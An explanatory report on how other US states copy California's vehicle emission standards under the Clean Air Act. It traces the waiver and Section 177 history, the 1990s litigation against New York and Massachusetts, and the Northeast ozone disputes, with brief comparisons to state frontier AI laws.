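# How States Adopt California's Vehicle Emission Standards, and What That Suggests for State Frontier AI Laws

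## Why the United States has two sets of vehicle emission rules

A new car in the United States has to meet one of two sets of limits on the pollution it emits. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes one set, and the California Air Resources Board (CARB), a state agency, writes the other. Federal law forbids the other 49 states from writing a third, but it lets them copy California's limits into their own law. The federal limits apply in states that don't. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia have copied at least some of California's limits. This is an opt-in cascade, in which one state writes a rule and others choose, one by one, to adopt it.

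California's rules cover several kinds of pollution, and other states do not always adopt all of the rules. The oldest rules limit criteria pollutants, the common ones (ozone, carbon monoxide, fine particles and a few others) for which EPA sets maximum concentrations in outdoor air. Newer rules limit greenhouse gases, chiefly carbon dioxide, which warm the climate wherever the car is driven. In 2002 California became the first state to legislate on greenhouse gases from cars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025), and the limits began with model year 2009. (A model year is a manufacturer's annual production period, which usually starts some months before the calendar year of the same number.) Another rule requires a rising share of each manufacturer's sales to be zero-emission vehicles (ZEVs), meaning cars with no exhaust,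 such as battery-electric ones.

### Smog and the first standards

The United States has two sets of vehicle emission rules because California began regulating before the federal government did. Los Angeles and the San Joaquin Valley, the farming region to its north, had severe smog. In 1959 the state legislature ordered California's Director of Public Health to determine, by February 1960, how much exhaust pollution people could tolerate. The law counted "prevention of irritation to the senses" as part of public health. Over the next decade, the health department and then the Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board, which CARB later replaced, produced the country's first vehicle emission standards. These covered exhaust and the unburned fuel vapour that leaks from the crankcase, the housing at the bottom of the engine.

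Carmakers fought California's emission standards and lost. According to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), they then argued that California was a special case that neither the federal government nor other states needed to follow. Within a few years, New York, Pennsylvania and other states began to consider their own emission rules, and the industry started asking for a national standard.

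### The 1967 bargain

Congress first took up the matter in 1965. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare handled air pollution then, because EPA was not created until 1970. James Quigley, an assistant secretary at the department, asked a Senate subcommittee to imagine Delaware, the District of Columbia, Maryland and Pennsylvania each passing a different law on car exhaust. "You would go out of your mind", he said, trying to design engines for all of them. The National Academies' *Regulation of Emissions from New Mobile Sources*, a history of these provisions, treats his testimony as the main basis for Congress's decision to give the department power to set national standards.

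National standards alone did not remove the worry, because states could still add their own. By 1967 Congress was hearing evidence that several states were preparing to do so. Manufacturers asked for a single standard, and the department asked for outright preemption, meaning that federal law would displace state law on the same matter. Committees in both chambers agreed, and their reasons concerned production much more than air quality. The House committee pointed out that carmakers fix their designs far in advance and need to know early which limits will apply. The Senate committee expected conflicting standards to disrupt the industry and raise prices for buyers. Even lenient state standards would have caused much the same problems if they had differed from one another.

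In early discussions, members of Congress favoured preempting all 50 states, but California's delegation talked them out of it with two arguments. The first was that California needed tighter limits. The Senate committee found that in 15 years of debate, only California had shown conditions different enough from the rest of the country to justify them. The second was that California could test rules for other states. Representative John Moss called the state "a unique laboratory", and Senator George Murphy described it as a testing agent whose research would benefit the whole country. These arguments are in some tension, because other states have little obvious reason to want rules designed for a local problem, yet a laboratory is useful only if others eventually use its results. Congress accepted both arguments, but in 1967 it gave other states no way to adopt California's standards.

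According to the National Academies, a federal appeals court later observed that manufacturers had wanted one standard and feared 51, and that the bargain left them with two. The Senate committee thought this tolerable because manufacturers would face only one possible departure from the national rules.

### Section 209: the ban and the waiver

The bargain is now in Section 209 of the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) reprints the section in full.

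The Clean Air Act bars states, and the cities and counties within them, from adopting or trying to enforce any standard on emissions from new motor vehicles or their engines. To keep states from getting around this ban, it also bars them from requiring their own emissions test or approval before a new car's first sale, title or registration. States can still regulate the use and movement of cars that are already registered. The act generally lets states set stricter rules than the federal government, as it does for factories and power plants, and new vehicles are the main exception.

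A waiver is EPA's decision to lift the ban for a particular California standard. The waiver provision applies to "any State" that had adopted emission standards for new vehicles, other than crankcase standards, before March 30, 1966. It doesn't name California, but California was the only state that had done so by then, so no other state can ever qualify, regardless of its air quality.

California has to make a finding of its own before it can have a waiver. It must determine that its standards, taken together, protect people's health and welfare no less than the federal ones do. EPA then has to grant the waiver unless it finds at least one of three things:

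- California's determination was "arbitrary and capricious", the phrase American courts use for an official decision without a reasonable basis.
- California does not need its own standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions".
- The standards, or the procedures for enforcing them, are not consistent with Section 202(a), the provision under which EPA writes its own vehicle standards. Those standards have to allow for what is technically feasible, what it costs and how much time manufacturers need.

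EPA cannot refuse a waiver just because it would have preferred a different policy. The burden is also on the agency, since the law requires EPA to grant the waiver unless one of the listed exceptions applies. Congress gave California more latitude in 1977. The original test required every California standard to be at least as protective as its federal counterpart. The 1977 version compares the two sets of standards as packages, so California can accept a looser limit on one pollutant to get a much tighter limit on another. The House committee behind the change wrote that EPA should not overturn California's judgment lightly, and should have "clear and compelling evidence" before refusing a waiver.

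According to EPA's *Vehicle Emissions California Waivers and Authorizations*, California files a waiver request, the agency announces a public hearing and takes written comments, and the administrator decides. California cannot enforce the rule until EPA grants the waiver. The state has made more than 100 requests since 1967, including amendments to older rules and requests about off-road engines, and the Congressional Research Service counts one denial among them.

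Another clause provides that, where a waiver applies, a vehicle that complies with California's standards also counts as complying with the federal ones, so a manufacturer does not have to demonstrate compliance twice for the same car.

### Letting other states copy

For ten years, only California could set its own emission standards for new cars. This became a problem for other states after 1970, when the modern Clean Air Act required them to bring their air within national limits by fixed deadlines. Many were failing, in large part because of pollution from cars, but they could not regulate new ones. States asked Congress for more freedom, including the right to use California's stricter standards. The House committee agreed that the ban on state standards was getting in the way of public health and holding back growth in the most polluted areas.

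The committee still considered the 1967 concern about 50 different cars valid. Section 177 of the act addressed both points by letting other states adopt California's vehicle standards on several conditions, mainly that their standards be identical to California's. The committee reasoned that this would put no undue burden on manufacturers, who had to build cars to those standards anyway. Congress also barred EPA from forcing any state to adopt California's standards.

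Congress added Section 177, the provision that lets other states copy California's standards, on August 7, 1977, according to the note printed under the section in the U.S. Code, where its title is *New motor vehicle emission standards in nonattainment areas*. A Congressional Research Service report attributes the provision to the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which is 13 years too late. The amendment of November 15, 1990 added one sentence at the end of the section, which stops copying states from forcing manufacturers to build a "third vehicle" that differs from both the federal car and the California one. The mistake probably arose because the 1990 law also created a separate copying provision for off-road engines, such as those in construction machinery.

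### How many states, and how much of the market

As of spring 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted some of California's vehicle standards. The Congressional Research Service cites CARB's estimate that these states and California together accounted for 39.7% of the country's new light-duty registrations (cars, SUVs, vans and pickups) and 25.4% of its new heavy-duty registrations (large trucks and buses). The report's summary gives the light-duty share as "more than 40%", so it is best stated as about two-fifths. Franchised dealers sold 16.2 million new light vehicles in 2025, according to the National Automobile Dealers Association's *2025 Annual Financial Profile of America's Franchised New-Car Dealerships*. Two-fifths of that is around 6.5 million vehicles a year.

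Most of this market share comes from the other states that adopted California's standards. The California Air Resources Board's *States that have Adopted California's Vehicle Standards under Section 177* (2022) lists California's own share of national light-duty sales as 11.0% as of December 2021. The years being compared don't match exactly, but adoption by other states has still roughly tripled, and probably somewhat more than tripled, the part of the market that California's choices can affect.

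The truck figure is less certain than the car figure. The California Air Resources Board's *States that have Adopted California's Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the current version of the table, bases its car shares on new registrations in 2025, but its truck and bus shares on a federal count of state registrations in 2024, which covers vehicles already on the road. The Congressional Research Service labels the 25.4% as new registrations, but if it comes from the same kind of count, it describes the trucks a state has rather than the trucks its companies are buying. The car share leaves out the District of Columbia, for which the dealers' association publishes no figure.

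Published counts of adopting states differ, mostly because they count different things. California has many vehicle standards, and a state can adopt some without the others. The Congressional Research Service counts any state that has adopted at least one of seven standards, four for cars and three for trucks. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) counts light-duty and heavy-duty standards separately, and finds that 17 states have adopted California's light-duty standards but only 10 have adopted its heavy-duty ones. Pennsylvania, for example, appears in CARB's December 2021 table with the criteria-pollutant rules from model year 2001 and the greenhouse gas rules from 2009, but its entry for the ZEV rule is blank. A list of "clean car" states may therefore include or omit Pennsylvania, depending on whether its compiler considers the ZEV sales quota essential.

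Other differences between the lists are more trivial. The Maryland Department of the Environment's *States Adopting California's Clean Cars Standards*, an older list, includes 13 states and the District of Columbia, but it counts California among the 13 and covers only those with the greenhouse gas rules. Only some lists include the District. People also disagree about whether adoption is still legally in force in a few places, including Virginia.

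These counts cover rules that states have adopted, some of which they may not be able to enforce. Congress passed resolutions against three of California's waivers in May 2025, and EPA sent Congress four more to review in June 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026).

### Why people compare this with AI laws

States have begun to pass laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models and the companies that train them, and Congress is again weighing whether to override them. The New Republic notes that New York has already imitated California's law. Fu and Phillips-Robins treat vehicle emissions as one precedent for when Congress steps in, and conclude that the car industry could live with two standards but not more. Under the Clean Air Act, any state may set stricter standards than the federal ones for power plants. For new cars, only California may do so, with EPA's permission, and other states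 may copy California's rules but not write their own. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, uses the precedent more loosely, presenting the Act as a model in which federal standards are a baseline and states may go further.

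## What a state must do to copy a California standard

A state can use Section 177 if EPA has approved the state's plan for cleaning up its air. The state's standards must be identical to California's, California must have a waiver for them for the model year in question, and both states must have adopted them at least two years before that model year begins. In 1990, Congress added a sentence that contains the third-vehicle ban and also forbids the copying state to limit sales of any vehicle that California has certified.

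Courts worked out what these conditions mean in practice largely through lawsuits that carmakers brought against New York and Massachusetts in the 1990s. Both states had copied California's low-emission vehicle (LEV) program. The program sorted new cars into four classes, the cleanest being zero-emission vehicles (ZEVs), and capped the average emissions of the cars each manufacturer sold in a year. Manufacturers could meet this fleet-average cap with any mix of cars, except that ZEVs had to make up 2% of sales from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003.

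### An approved plan, but no permission

States whose air exceeds the national limits must give EPA a plan for meeting them. When the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, decided *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation* (1994), 40 states did not meet the limits for ozone or carbon monoxide. A state without an adequate plan risked losing federal highway money or having to make new factories offset their emissions two to one. New York said that vehicles and other mobile sources produced more than 90% of its carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides.

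EPA approves the plan, but a state does not need its permission to copy California. Section 177 contains no approval step, and the National Academies recount that EPA acknowledged in 1994 that states could adopt the standards on their own. A state that copies California's rules for off-road engines has to notify EPA, but the agency cannot refuse. EPA has also concluded that it may not consider the effects of other states' copying when it decides on a California waiver. So no federal official has to judge whether a California rule makes sense in Vermont, and a carmaker that thinks a state has broken the conditions has to sue.

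### What has to be identical

California had paired its car rules with rules for cleaner gasoline, which contained less sulphur than fuel sold elsewhere. New York copied the car rules but not the fuel rules, which it judged not worth their cost. The carmakers argued that exhaust depends on the fuel as well as the car, so New York had adopted only part of California's standard. A federal district court rejected this argument in 1993, and the Second Circuit did the same in February 1994. Section 177 refers to California standards "for which a waiver has been granted", and California needs no waiver for its fuel rules, because a separate section of the act exempts them. New York therefore did not have to copy the fuel rules. It could not have copied them under Section 177 anyway, and would have needed EPA's approval under the fuel section.

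The carmakers' second argument about fuel was that gasoline outside California contained more sulphur, which would force them to modify their California cars and so create a third vehicle. The district court at first agreed, then decided that the facts were in dispute and ordered a trial. New York eventually won this point too. *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. New York State Dep't of Envtl. Conservation* (1996), a digest in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, records the appeals court's ruling that New York could leave out the low-sulphur fuel rules without violating the third-vehicle ban.

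A state does not have to copy everything. New York applied the LEV program only to light-duty vehicles, although California's version also covered medium-duty ones. EPA holds that a state may leave out any standard that is "clearly segregable" from the ones it adopts. It put the ZEV quota in this category, so a state like Pennsylvania can leave it out. But in 1994 EPA called the fleet average the heart of the program and wrote that states were probably obliged to include it, though it never formally ruled on the point. Massachusetts had left the fleet average out of its 1992 rule, which banned the sale of new federal cars and let buyers determine the mix of California cars.

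The identical-standards rule also does not cover enforcement. According to the National Academies, EPA told Congress in 1991 that a copying state could not create its own test for new cars, but could run its own enforcement program if this put no undue burden on manufacturers. The Second Circuit agreed in 1996 that a state's means of enforcement need not match California's. This gave states a reason to describe a disputed rule as enforcement, as New York later tried to do with its ZEV quota.

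### Adopting before California has its waiver

New York's rule took effect on May 28, 1992, more than seven months before EPA granted California's waiver on January 7, 1993. The carmakers argued that New York could not adopt the rule until EPA granted the waiver, and that the two years' notice should run from then. New York replied that it could adopt the rule before the waiver was granted as long as it waited until afterward to enforce it.

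Both the district court and the Second Circuit sided with New York. The appeals court read the waiver as a precondition for enforcing a standard, and thought that early adoption helped manufacturers by giving them advance notice. It found their complaint about uncertainty "a bit disingenuous", since they knew that EPA almost always approved California's requests. That was a fair description in 1994, but the argument is weaker now that EPA has withdrawn a waiver, in 2019, and Congress has passed resolutions against three more.

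The ruling has mattered because EPA is often slow. California asked for a waiver in August 1990 for its on-board diagnostic rules, which require a car to monitor its own emission controls. EPA granted it in October 1996, although the rules applied from model year 1994. In August 1999, EPA approved limits on fuel vapour for model years 1996 to 1998, after all three had ended. If copying states had to wait for the waiver and then give two years' notice, they would sometimes be most of a decade behind California. Under the ruling, they can adopt a rule at about the same time as California, but they may not be able to enforce it yet.

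### Two years' notice

New York wanted its rule to start with model year 1995. The Second Circuit counted from the day the rule took effect, not from the day the state filed it a month earlier, so the two years ran to May 28, 1994. General Motors showed that it would start building all its 1995 models before then. There were three views of what followed:

- New York, with EPA's support, wanted to apply the deadline separately to each engine family, a group of vehicles with the same emission-control design. Designs that entered production after the deadline would have to comply.
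- The district court had exempted only those manufacturers that started building 1995 models too early.
- The carmakers wanted a single date for the whole industry, which would exempt every 1995 model.

The appeals court chose the industry-wide date. It reasoned that a fleet average is hard to run if it covers only some of a manufacturer's cars, and that manufacturers can't easily trade credits if only some of them are under the rule. The court barred New York from enforcing the program for model year 1995.

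Massachusetts had adopted its version on January 31, 1992, and two manufacturers planned to start building 1995 models less than two years later. In *American Automobile v. Commissioner, MA EPA*, decided in August 1994, the First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts, declined to follow the neighbouring circuit's ruling. Massachusetts had no fleet-average requirement that splitting a model year would complicate. The court also rejected the claim that EPA had invented its engine-family definition for the litigation, since the agency had published it in a 1987 circular. It upheld the lower court's refusal to block the Massachusetts rule, so for model year 1995 the same clause led to opposite results in two adjoining states.

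The courts could disagree because Section 177 leaves EPA to define by regulation when a model year starts, and EPA had not yet done so. In January 1995, EPA issued a rule defining the term for Section 177.

States that copied the same rule within months of each other can have different starting years because of when model years legally begin. Under the 1987 circular, the production period for a model year cannot begin before January 2 of the previous calendar year. California's Advanced Clean Cars II (ACC II), which requires all new cars to be ZEVs by 2035, starts with model year 2026. The production period for 2026 models could therefore begin as early as January 2, 2025. To cover all of them, a state had to adopt ACC II two years earlier, by January 2, 2023.

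Suppose one state's adoption took effect on December 30, 2022. Its two years ended on December 30, 2024, three days before the 2026 model year could begin, so its first model year is 2026, the same as California's. Suppose another state adopted on September 1, 2023. Its two years ended on September 1, 2025, when manufacturers could already have been building 2026 models for eight months. Its first full model year is therefore 2027, which could begin no earlier than January 2, 2026. On the engine-family reading, the state might have been able to apply the standard to any 2026 designs that entered production after September 1, but that would have meant two sets of rules within one model year. A state that adopted in the second week of January 2023 would also have had to wait until model year 2027 for its first full year.

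### ZEV quotas and the third vehicle

The carmakers' most important target was the ZEV quota, and in 1993 the district court ruled for them on it. They argued that the quota violated the ban on limiting sales of California-certified cars. If 10% of a manufacturer's sales must be ZEVs, then at most 90% can be other cars, so the state has limited sales of those cars. The court agreed. It also accepted that electric cars for New York would need different features because of the climate and the market, which would make them third vehicles.

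The Second Circuit reversed both findings. It pointed out that New York had not capped sales of gasoline cars, because a manufacturer could sell as many as it liked if it also sold enough ZEVs or bought credits from a competitor. The court thought Congress had meant to stop states from shutting out a particular type of California car, not from influencing how many of each type people bought. It admitted that the quota might affect sales of other cars but held that this was different from limiting them, which is a rather thin distinction. The court's better argument was that Section 177 requires states that adopt California's standards to copy them exactly. California had a quota, so it would be strange if New York broke the law by copying it. The fleet average would also have been unlawful on the carmakers' reading, since it too pushes manufacturers towards some cars and away from others.

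The carmakers had argued that New York's rules would create a third vehicle because an electric car there would need a stronger heater than one in California. The court replied that the choice of heater was a marketing decision that New York did not dictate. It left open what would happen if a cold climate required changes to the emission controls themselves, or made the car useless for basic transport. Two years later, in a 1996 opinion quoted by the National Academies, the court said that a state "can never violate" the third-vehicle ban if its standards are identical to California's and it enforces them no more burdensomely than California does. On this reading, the ban mainly stops states from using tests or penalties to demand a different car, and adds few requirements for a state that copies California faithfully.

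### When California changes its mind

In 1996, California repealed its ZEV quota for model years 1998 to 2002. It instead signed agreements with the seven largest carmakers, who promised to bring a certain number of ZEVs to the state. New York kept the original quota, and the carmakers sued again.

New York argued that the quota was a way of enforcing the fleet average, not a standard, so the federal ban did not apply to it. The district court agreed, but the Second Circuit disagreed in *American Automobile Manufacturers Association v. Cahill* in August 1998. It defined a standard as a measure that aims to lower emissions, and enforcement as a way of making sure a standard works, such as periodic testing. A requirement to sell zero-emission cars has no purpose except to lower emissions, so it is a standard.

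Because the quota counted as a standard, New York could keep it only if California had the same quota for those years, and California had dropped it. The waiver EPA had granted for the quota in 1993 was not enough. The court also reasoned that letting New York keep a rule California had dropped might force manufacturers to build cars for New York alone, which Congress had meant to avoid. A third state might then revive the original quota for medium-duty vehicles, which New York had left out, and the country would have four sets of rules.

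Massachusetts tried to copy the agreements by rewriting its quota to match what the carmakers had promised California. It left out what California had promised in return, to help with infrastructure for the new cars. The First Circuit asked EPA for its opinion, and in 1999 EPA supported Massachusetts. The agency thought voluntary agreements were not normally standards but that these were, partly because they had replaced a binding quota and carried severe penalties. It also saw signs that California and the carmakers had chosen agreements so that other states could not copy them.

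In *Association of International Automobile Manufacturers v. Commissioner, Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection*, Chief Judge Torruella (2000) ruled against the state anyway. He held that the court owed no special deference to a letter that EPA called advisory. He agreed with EPA's general view of voluntary agreements and saw no good reason for an exception. Since the agreements were not standards, Massachusetts had no California standard to match, and federal law preempted its quota. EPA had worried about this outcome. If California replaces a regulation with a contract, the states that copied the regulation lose it and don't gain the contract.

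### Putting the standard into state law

Section 177 does not specify how a state should adopt a standard, so the procedure depends on the state's own law. New York's Department of Environmental Conservation adopted the LEV program by rule, using its existing general authority to make regulations, so the legislature did not need to vote again. A legislature can also pass a statute that orders the agency to adopt California's standards, as Virginia's did in 2021. An agency rule is usually quicker to make, but a new governor's appointees can repeal it by the same procedure. If a statute requires the rule, they cannot repeal it unless the legislature changes the statute.

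A state that copies a California standard must decide what happens when California amends it. States often incorporate California's regulations by reference, which means they cite the text instead of writing it out. New York did this for the procedures manufacturers use to certify their cars. A fixed reference adopts the text as it stood on a certain date, while a rolling reference also adopts any later amendments.

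*Cahill* shows the risk of a fixed reference. When California changes its standard, the other state's copy is no longer identical, and that state can lose the power to enforce it even if it has done nothing. The state then has to notice the change and hold its own proceedings to update its rule. A rolling reference avoids this, but it lets California officials change another state's law, which courts in some states treat as an unlawful transfer of legislative power. A legislature can also order its agency to update the rule whenever California does, which keeps a local hearing but takes longer.

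The two-year condition also complicates updates. According to the National Academies, EPA holds that each new set of California standards needs its own two years' notice, but minor revisions within the scope of an existing waiver do not. A state that is slow to copy a major revision may therefore spend a model year or more with an old rule that no longer matches California's and a new one that has not started.

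### Does Section 177 cover greenhouse gases?

The New York and Massachusetts cases were about smog, as was the 1977 debate in Congress. States later used the same provision, Section 177, to copy California's greenhouse gas standards. In 2019, EPA withdrew California's waiver for its greenhouse gas standards for model years 2021 to 2025 and announced in the same action that Section 177 did not allow other states to copy such standards. Under that reading, other states could not have adopted California's greenhouse gas standards for cars even if California had regained its waiver.

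EPA based its argument on where Congress had put the provision. Section 177 is in the part of the Clean Air Act on areas that fail to meet national air-quality limits. The section's title refers to "nonattainment areas", and only states with plans under that part can use it. EPA has set no such limit for carbon dioxide, so no state needs a plan to meet one. The agency concluded that Congress had meant the section to help states deal with local pollution, which greenhouse gas standards do not directly address.

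This reading is a reasonable account of what Congress intended in 1977, but it fits the wording less well. The text covers "standards relating to control of emissions from new motor vehicles" and does not name any pollutants. A state must have an approved plan, but nothing in the text requires the standard to serve that plan. American courts generally use a section's title to resolve an ambiguity, not to narrow clear wording.

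Under the next administration, EPA restored California's waiver and withdrew its 2019 reading of Section 177. EPA's *Initial Brief of Respondents* (2023), filed when Ohio and other states challenged the decision, dates it to March 14, 2022. EPA reasoned that a decision about California's waiver was the wrong place to interpret other states' powers, since it had no role in approving what those states adopted. The withdrawal did not settle whether the 2019 reading was right, so a later administration could take it up again.

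### California's rule or the federal one

Under these conditions, a state can adopt California's version of a standard or stay with the federal one. Its officials can hold hearings on a California rule and vote it down, but they cannot amend it. In the 1990s, for example, a state that thought California's 10% quota for 2003 too ambitious could not require 5% instead. Regulating buyers instead of manufacturers would not have helped, because the US Supreme Court held in 2004 that the federal ban also covered rules that told fleet operators around Los Angeles which kinds of vehicle to buy.

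## How the first states joined, 1990 to 2009

States gained the right to copy California's car standards in 1977, but none used it until 1990. New York was the first, in September of that year, according to *Light-Duty-Vehicle Emissions Standards*, a 2006 National Academies case study of how California's rules spread.

### Why nobody copied California before 1990

Adopting California's standards in the 1980s would probably have gained a state little. In 1977 California allowed new cars 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile and the federal government allowed 1.5, according to figures that the National Academies reprint. But a state has to give two years' notice before California's standards take effect there, so even a state that acted at once could hardly have started before model year 1980, when the federal limit also fell to 0.41. From 1981 the federal limit on carbon monoxide was stricter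 than California's, at 3.4 grams per mile against 7. California's limit was clearly stricter only for nitrogen oxides, at 0.4 from 1982, while the federal limit stayed at 1.0 until model year 1994.

In 1990, Congress gave areas with too much ozone, the main ingredient of smog, new deadlines for meeting the federal ozone standard, ranging from 1993 for the mildest cases to 2010 for the worst. These areas had already missed deadlines in 1975, in 1982 and, in some cases, in 1987. Congress also wrote new federal emission limits for cars into the statute and barred EPA from tightening them before model year 2004. The same year, California adopted the Low-Emission Vehicle (LEV) program, whose fleet-average limit on hydrocarbons fell from 0.25 grams per mile in 1994 to 0.062 in 2003. A state that wanted much cleaner new cars before 2004 could get them only by adopting California's standards.

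New York first adopted California's standards in 1990, in the version that preceded the LEV program. That year Massachusetts passed a statute ordering its environmental agency to adopt California's standards unless the agency could show, with substantial evidence, that they would cut pollution no more than the federal ones. The agency adopted the LEV program in early 1992, a few months before New York did, and Maine followed in 1993.

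New York said it needed the LEV program, along with many other measures, to meet the federal ozone limit. Massachusetts also wanted to protect local jobs. Susan Tierney, the state's environment secretary, called the program "a jobs issue for Massachusetts", because any pollution not cut from cars would have to be cut from industries that employed people in the state. Carmakers complained that this shifted the burden onto them. Few of them built cars in the Northeast, so states there could put much of the cost on companies and workers elsewhere, although local car buyers would presumably pay some of it.

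### The attempt to bind the whole Northeast

A northeastern state could not solve its ozone problem alone. Ozone forms when nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds from exhaust, solvents and fuel react in sunlight, and the reaction continues as the air drifts downwind. *Virginia v. EPA* (Randolph, 1997), a later appeals court opinion, recounts EPA's view that pollution from Washington added to Baltimore's ozone, pollution from Baltimore added to Philadelphia's, and so on through New York to Boston. Massachusetts could therefore adopt California's standards and still have ozone caused partly by cars sold in Maryland. Virginia, at the upwind end, would pay for cleaner cars while much of the benefit went to its neighbours.

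Congress created the Ozone Transport Commission in 1990 to deal with ozone pollution that crosses state lines. Its members were the governors of 12 states, from Virginia to Maine, and the mayor of the District of Columbia. In October 1991, all 13 jurisdictions pledged to adopt California's Low-Emission Vehicle (LEV) program, but most did not follow through. The car and oil industries fought the program, and some legislators doubted that it would do much good. Connecticut decided that it would cost too much and would not earn enough credit towards the state's clean-air plan in time. Pennsylvania and New Jersey adopted the standards on the condition that enough other northeastern states also put them into effect. That condition is sensible for any one state, but if many states set it, the program does not get started.

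In August 1993, Maine, Maryland and Massachusetts tried to break the deadlock by asking the commission to use an unusual power. If a majority of its members recommended a measure and EPA approved it, every member state had to adopt it. A state that refused faced the usual penalties for an inadequate clean-air plan, and EPA could write the plan for it. On February 1, 1994, the commission voted to ask EPA to require cars that met California's standards across the region. The National Academies give the vote as nine to four. The court's opinion names the same four opponents (Virginia, Delaware, New Hampshire and New Jersey) but counts only seven states and the District in favour, one fewer than the National Academies' count.

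EPA's *Final Rule on Ozone Transport Commission* (1995) granted the request. States could leave out the ZEV quota, but they had to meet California's fleet average.

On paper, the rule let a state choose other measures instead of California's vehicle standards. EPA had concluded that the region needed to cut nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds, the two ingredients of ozone, by at least 50% each from 1990 levels. All the other measures it considered practicable would cut nitrogen oxides by 35.9% and volatile organic compounds by 37%. A state that refused California's standards had to find the remaining 14.1 and 13 percentage points from measures that EPA had already judged impracticable. California's standards would have provided only 4 and 2 points by 2005, but EPA required nothing further from a state that adopted them. A state that refused therefore had to cut nitrogen oxides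 by 3.5 times as much as the standards would have, and volatile organic compounds by 6.5 times as much. EPA conceded that no state would seriously consider this alternative.

Virginia and trade associations for carmakers and dealers sued in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most challenges to national regulations. In an opinion by Judge Raymond Randolph, the court treated the rule as an order to adopt California's program, because the rule's alternative was not a real option. It held that EPA's general power over state clean-air plans did not include choosing a state's methods. The Supreme Court had already said in 1975 that EPA sets the air-quality goal and the state decides how to reach it.

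Randolph accepted that the 1990 law let EPA impose measures that the commission recommended, but he found that two more specific provisions ruled out this one. The first, Section 177, says that a state "may" copy California, and the House committee behind it wrote in 1977 that EPA must not make copying a condition for approving a state's plan. The second was the ban on tighter federal car limits before 2004. If EPA could order 12 states to adopt California's limits, those limits would in effect be federal, and the ban would mean little. EPA replied that the states would be using their own authority, but this was hard to believe of Virginia, whose governor had voted against the plan.

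The court struck down the order for every state, including those that had voted for it. EPA had based its calculations on the whole region taking part, so they no longer held once Virginia could stay out. The judges decided the case on the statute, so they did not rule on the claim that Congress had given a group of governors too much power. The *Environmental Law Reporter*'s digest of the rehearing, *Virginia v. EPA*, records that the court later restored one part of the rule, its definition of a model year.

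After 1997, then, a group of states could coordinate their adoptions, but neither they nor EPA could make a reluctant neighbour join.

### The carmakers' counter-offer

Carmakers had started looking for another way to avoid California's program in the Northeast well before the ruling. In the autumn of 1993, after Massachusetts, New York and Maine had adopted the LEV program, manufacturers offered to make the cars they sold in the 49 other states cleaner than federal law required if the northeastern states gave up California's program, and above all its ZEV quota. EPA supervised the talks, which took more than four years. It published its plan for the National Low Emission Vehicle program in October 1995 and completed it in early 1998.

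The program had to be voluntary because EPA could not tighten the federal limits before model year 2004. Manufacturers would sell the cleaner cars in the Northeast from 1999 and across the country from 2001, and the program would last until model year 2006. It did not include a ZEV quota or California's standards for medium-duty vehicles.

New York, Massachusetts, Maine and Vermont refused to join because they wanted to keep both of those. The other northeastern states accepted the offer. EPA calculated that even with four states outside it, the national program would cut pollution in the Northeast more than if every state there had adopted California's rules. People move to the region with cars they bought elsewhere, and those cars would be cleaner. The program could also start sooner, because the remaining states would have needed time to adopt California's rules and then give two years'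 notice.

The four holdouts may have had other reasons for staying out of the national program, but by EPA's figures they could have gotten most of the smog reduction without California's rules. Maine's decision looks odd in hindsight, because it turned down the national program partly to keep its ZEV quota, then repealed the quota two years later, in 2000.

The National Academies conclude that manufacturers would have had no incentive to make the offer if Section 177 had not let other states adopt California's rules. This seems right, since three adoptions and a credible threat of more were enough to get cleaner cars into states that had not adopted California's rules. The National Academies also treat the offer as proof that building cars to two standards is a substantial burden, which is less certain. Manufacturers also wanted to avoid having to sell electric cars in the Northeast, and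 they might have made the offer for that reason even if two sets of exhaust limits had cost them little.

### What states said they weighed

Smog became a weaker reason to copy California in model year 2004. California's second LEV program (LEV II) began that year, but so did the new federal Tier 2 limits, which drew on technology that California's rules had prompted. Connecticut, Rhode Island and New Jersey still adopted California's rules.

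Air-quality agencies disagreed about the size of the remaining benefit. Northeast States for Coordinated Air Use Management (NESCAUM), an agency run by the region's air-quality officials, estimated in 2003 that by 2020 LEV II would cut hydrocarbons from vehicles about 15% more than Tier 2. Connecticut and Rhode Island used this analysis to support their adoptions. EPA replied that NESCAUM had not followed its modelling guidelines, and estimated the benefit at about 1%. In 2005 NESCAUM revised its estimate to 7.6% for the four states that had adopted earlier and 4.8% for Connecticut, Rhode Island and New Jersey. It found a larger benefit for nitrogen oxides, 10.8% in those three states. The models differ in several ways, so all of these estimates are uncertain, but the hydrocarbon benefit for Connecticut and Rhode Island was probably much smaller than the 15% they had relied on.

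States did even less work of their own on costs, mostly repeating CARB's estimates of how much the technology would add to the price of a car. They did not try to estimate what it would cost to run and enforce the program, or what dealers would pay to handle different versions of the same model. New York predicted that the ZEV quota would not affect dealers. Massachusetts expected dealers to spend more on training mechanics but to earn it back through higher sales. The National Academies' committee also found no sign that states had estimated what California's standards alone would do for local ozone levels or for health. States had some reason to rely on CARB, since Section 177 gives them only two options and CARB had already studied one in detail. But CARB's analysis covered the rule's effects in California, where the climate, car market and pollution are different from those in other states.

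Maryland did look at administrative and practical costs. It estimated that LEV II would cut 2020 emissions of volatile organic compounds by 5% and nitrogen oxides by 6% compared with Tier 2, but it found that the ZEV quota would bring substantial infrastructure costs and decided not to adopt LEV II. It reversed that decision in 2007.

Some states adopted LEV II more because of the rules they expected to follow it than because of LEV II itself. EPA had no plans for a successor to Tier 2, and officials in the Northeast expected California to tighten its standards again before the federal government did. A state that had already adopted California's program would find it easier to adopt the next version.

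Neighbours' choices mattered in the second round too. Dealers often swap cars across state borders, which makes it harder for carmakers to meet a separate average in each state. Carmakers also tend to supply a small state along with those around it. The National Academies' *Assessment of Different Approaches to Setting Mobile-Source Standards* found evidence that very clean hybrids, which earned carmakers partial ZEV credit in nearby states, were also on sale in Maine while it had no quota. A small state surrounded by adopters might therefore get some of the benefit without adopting the standards itself.

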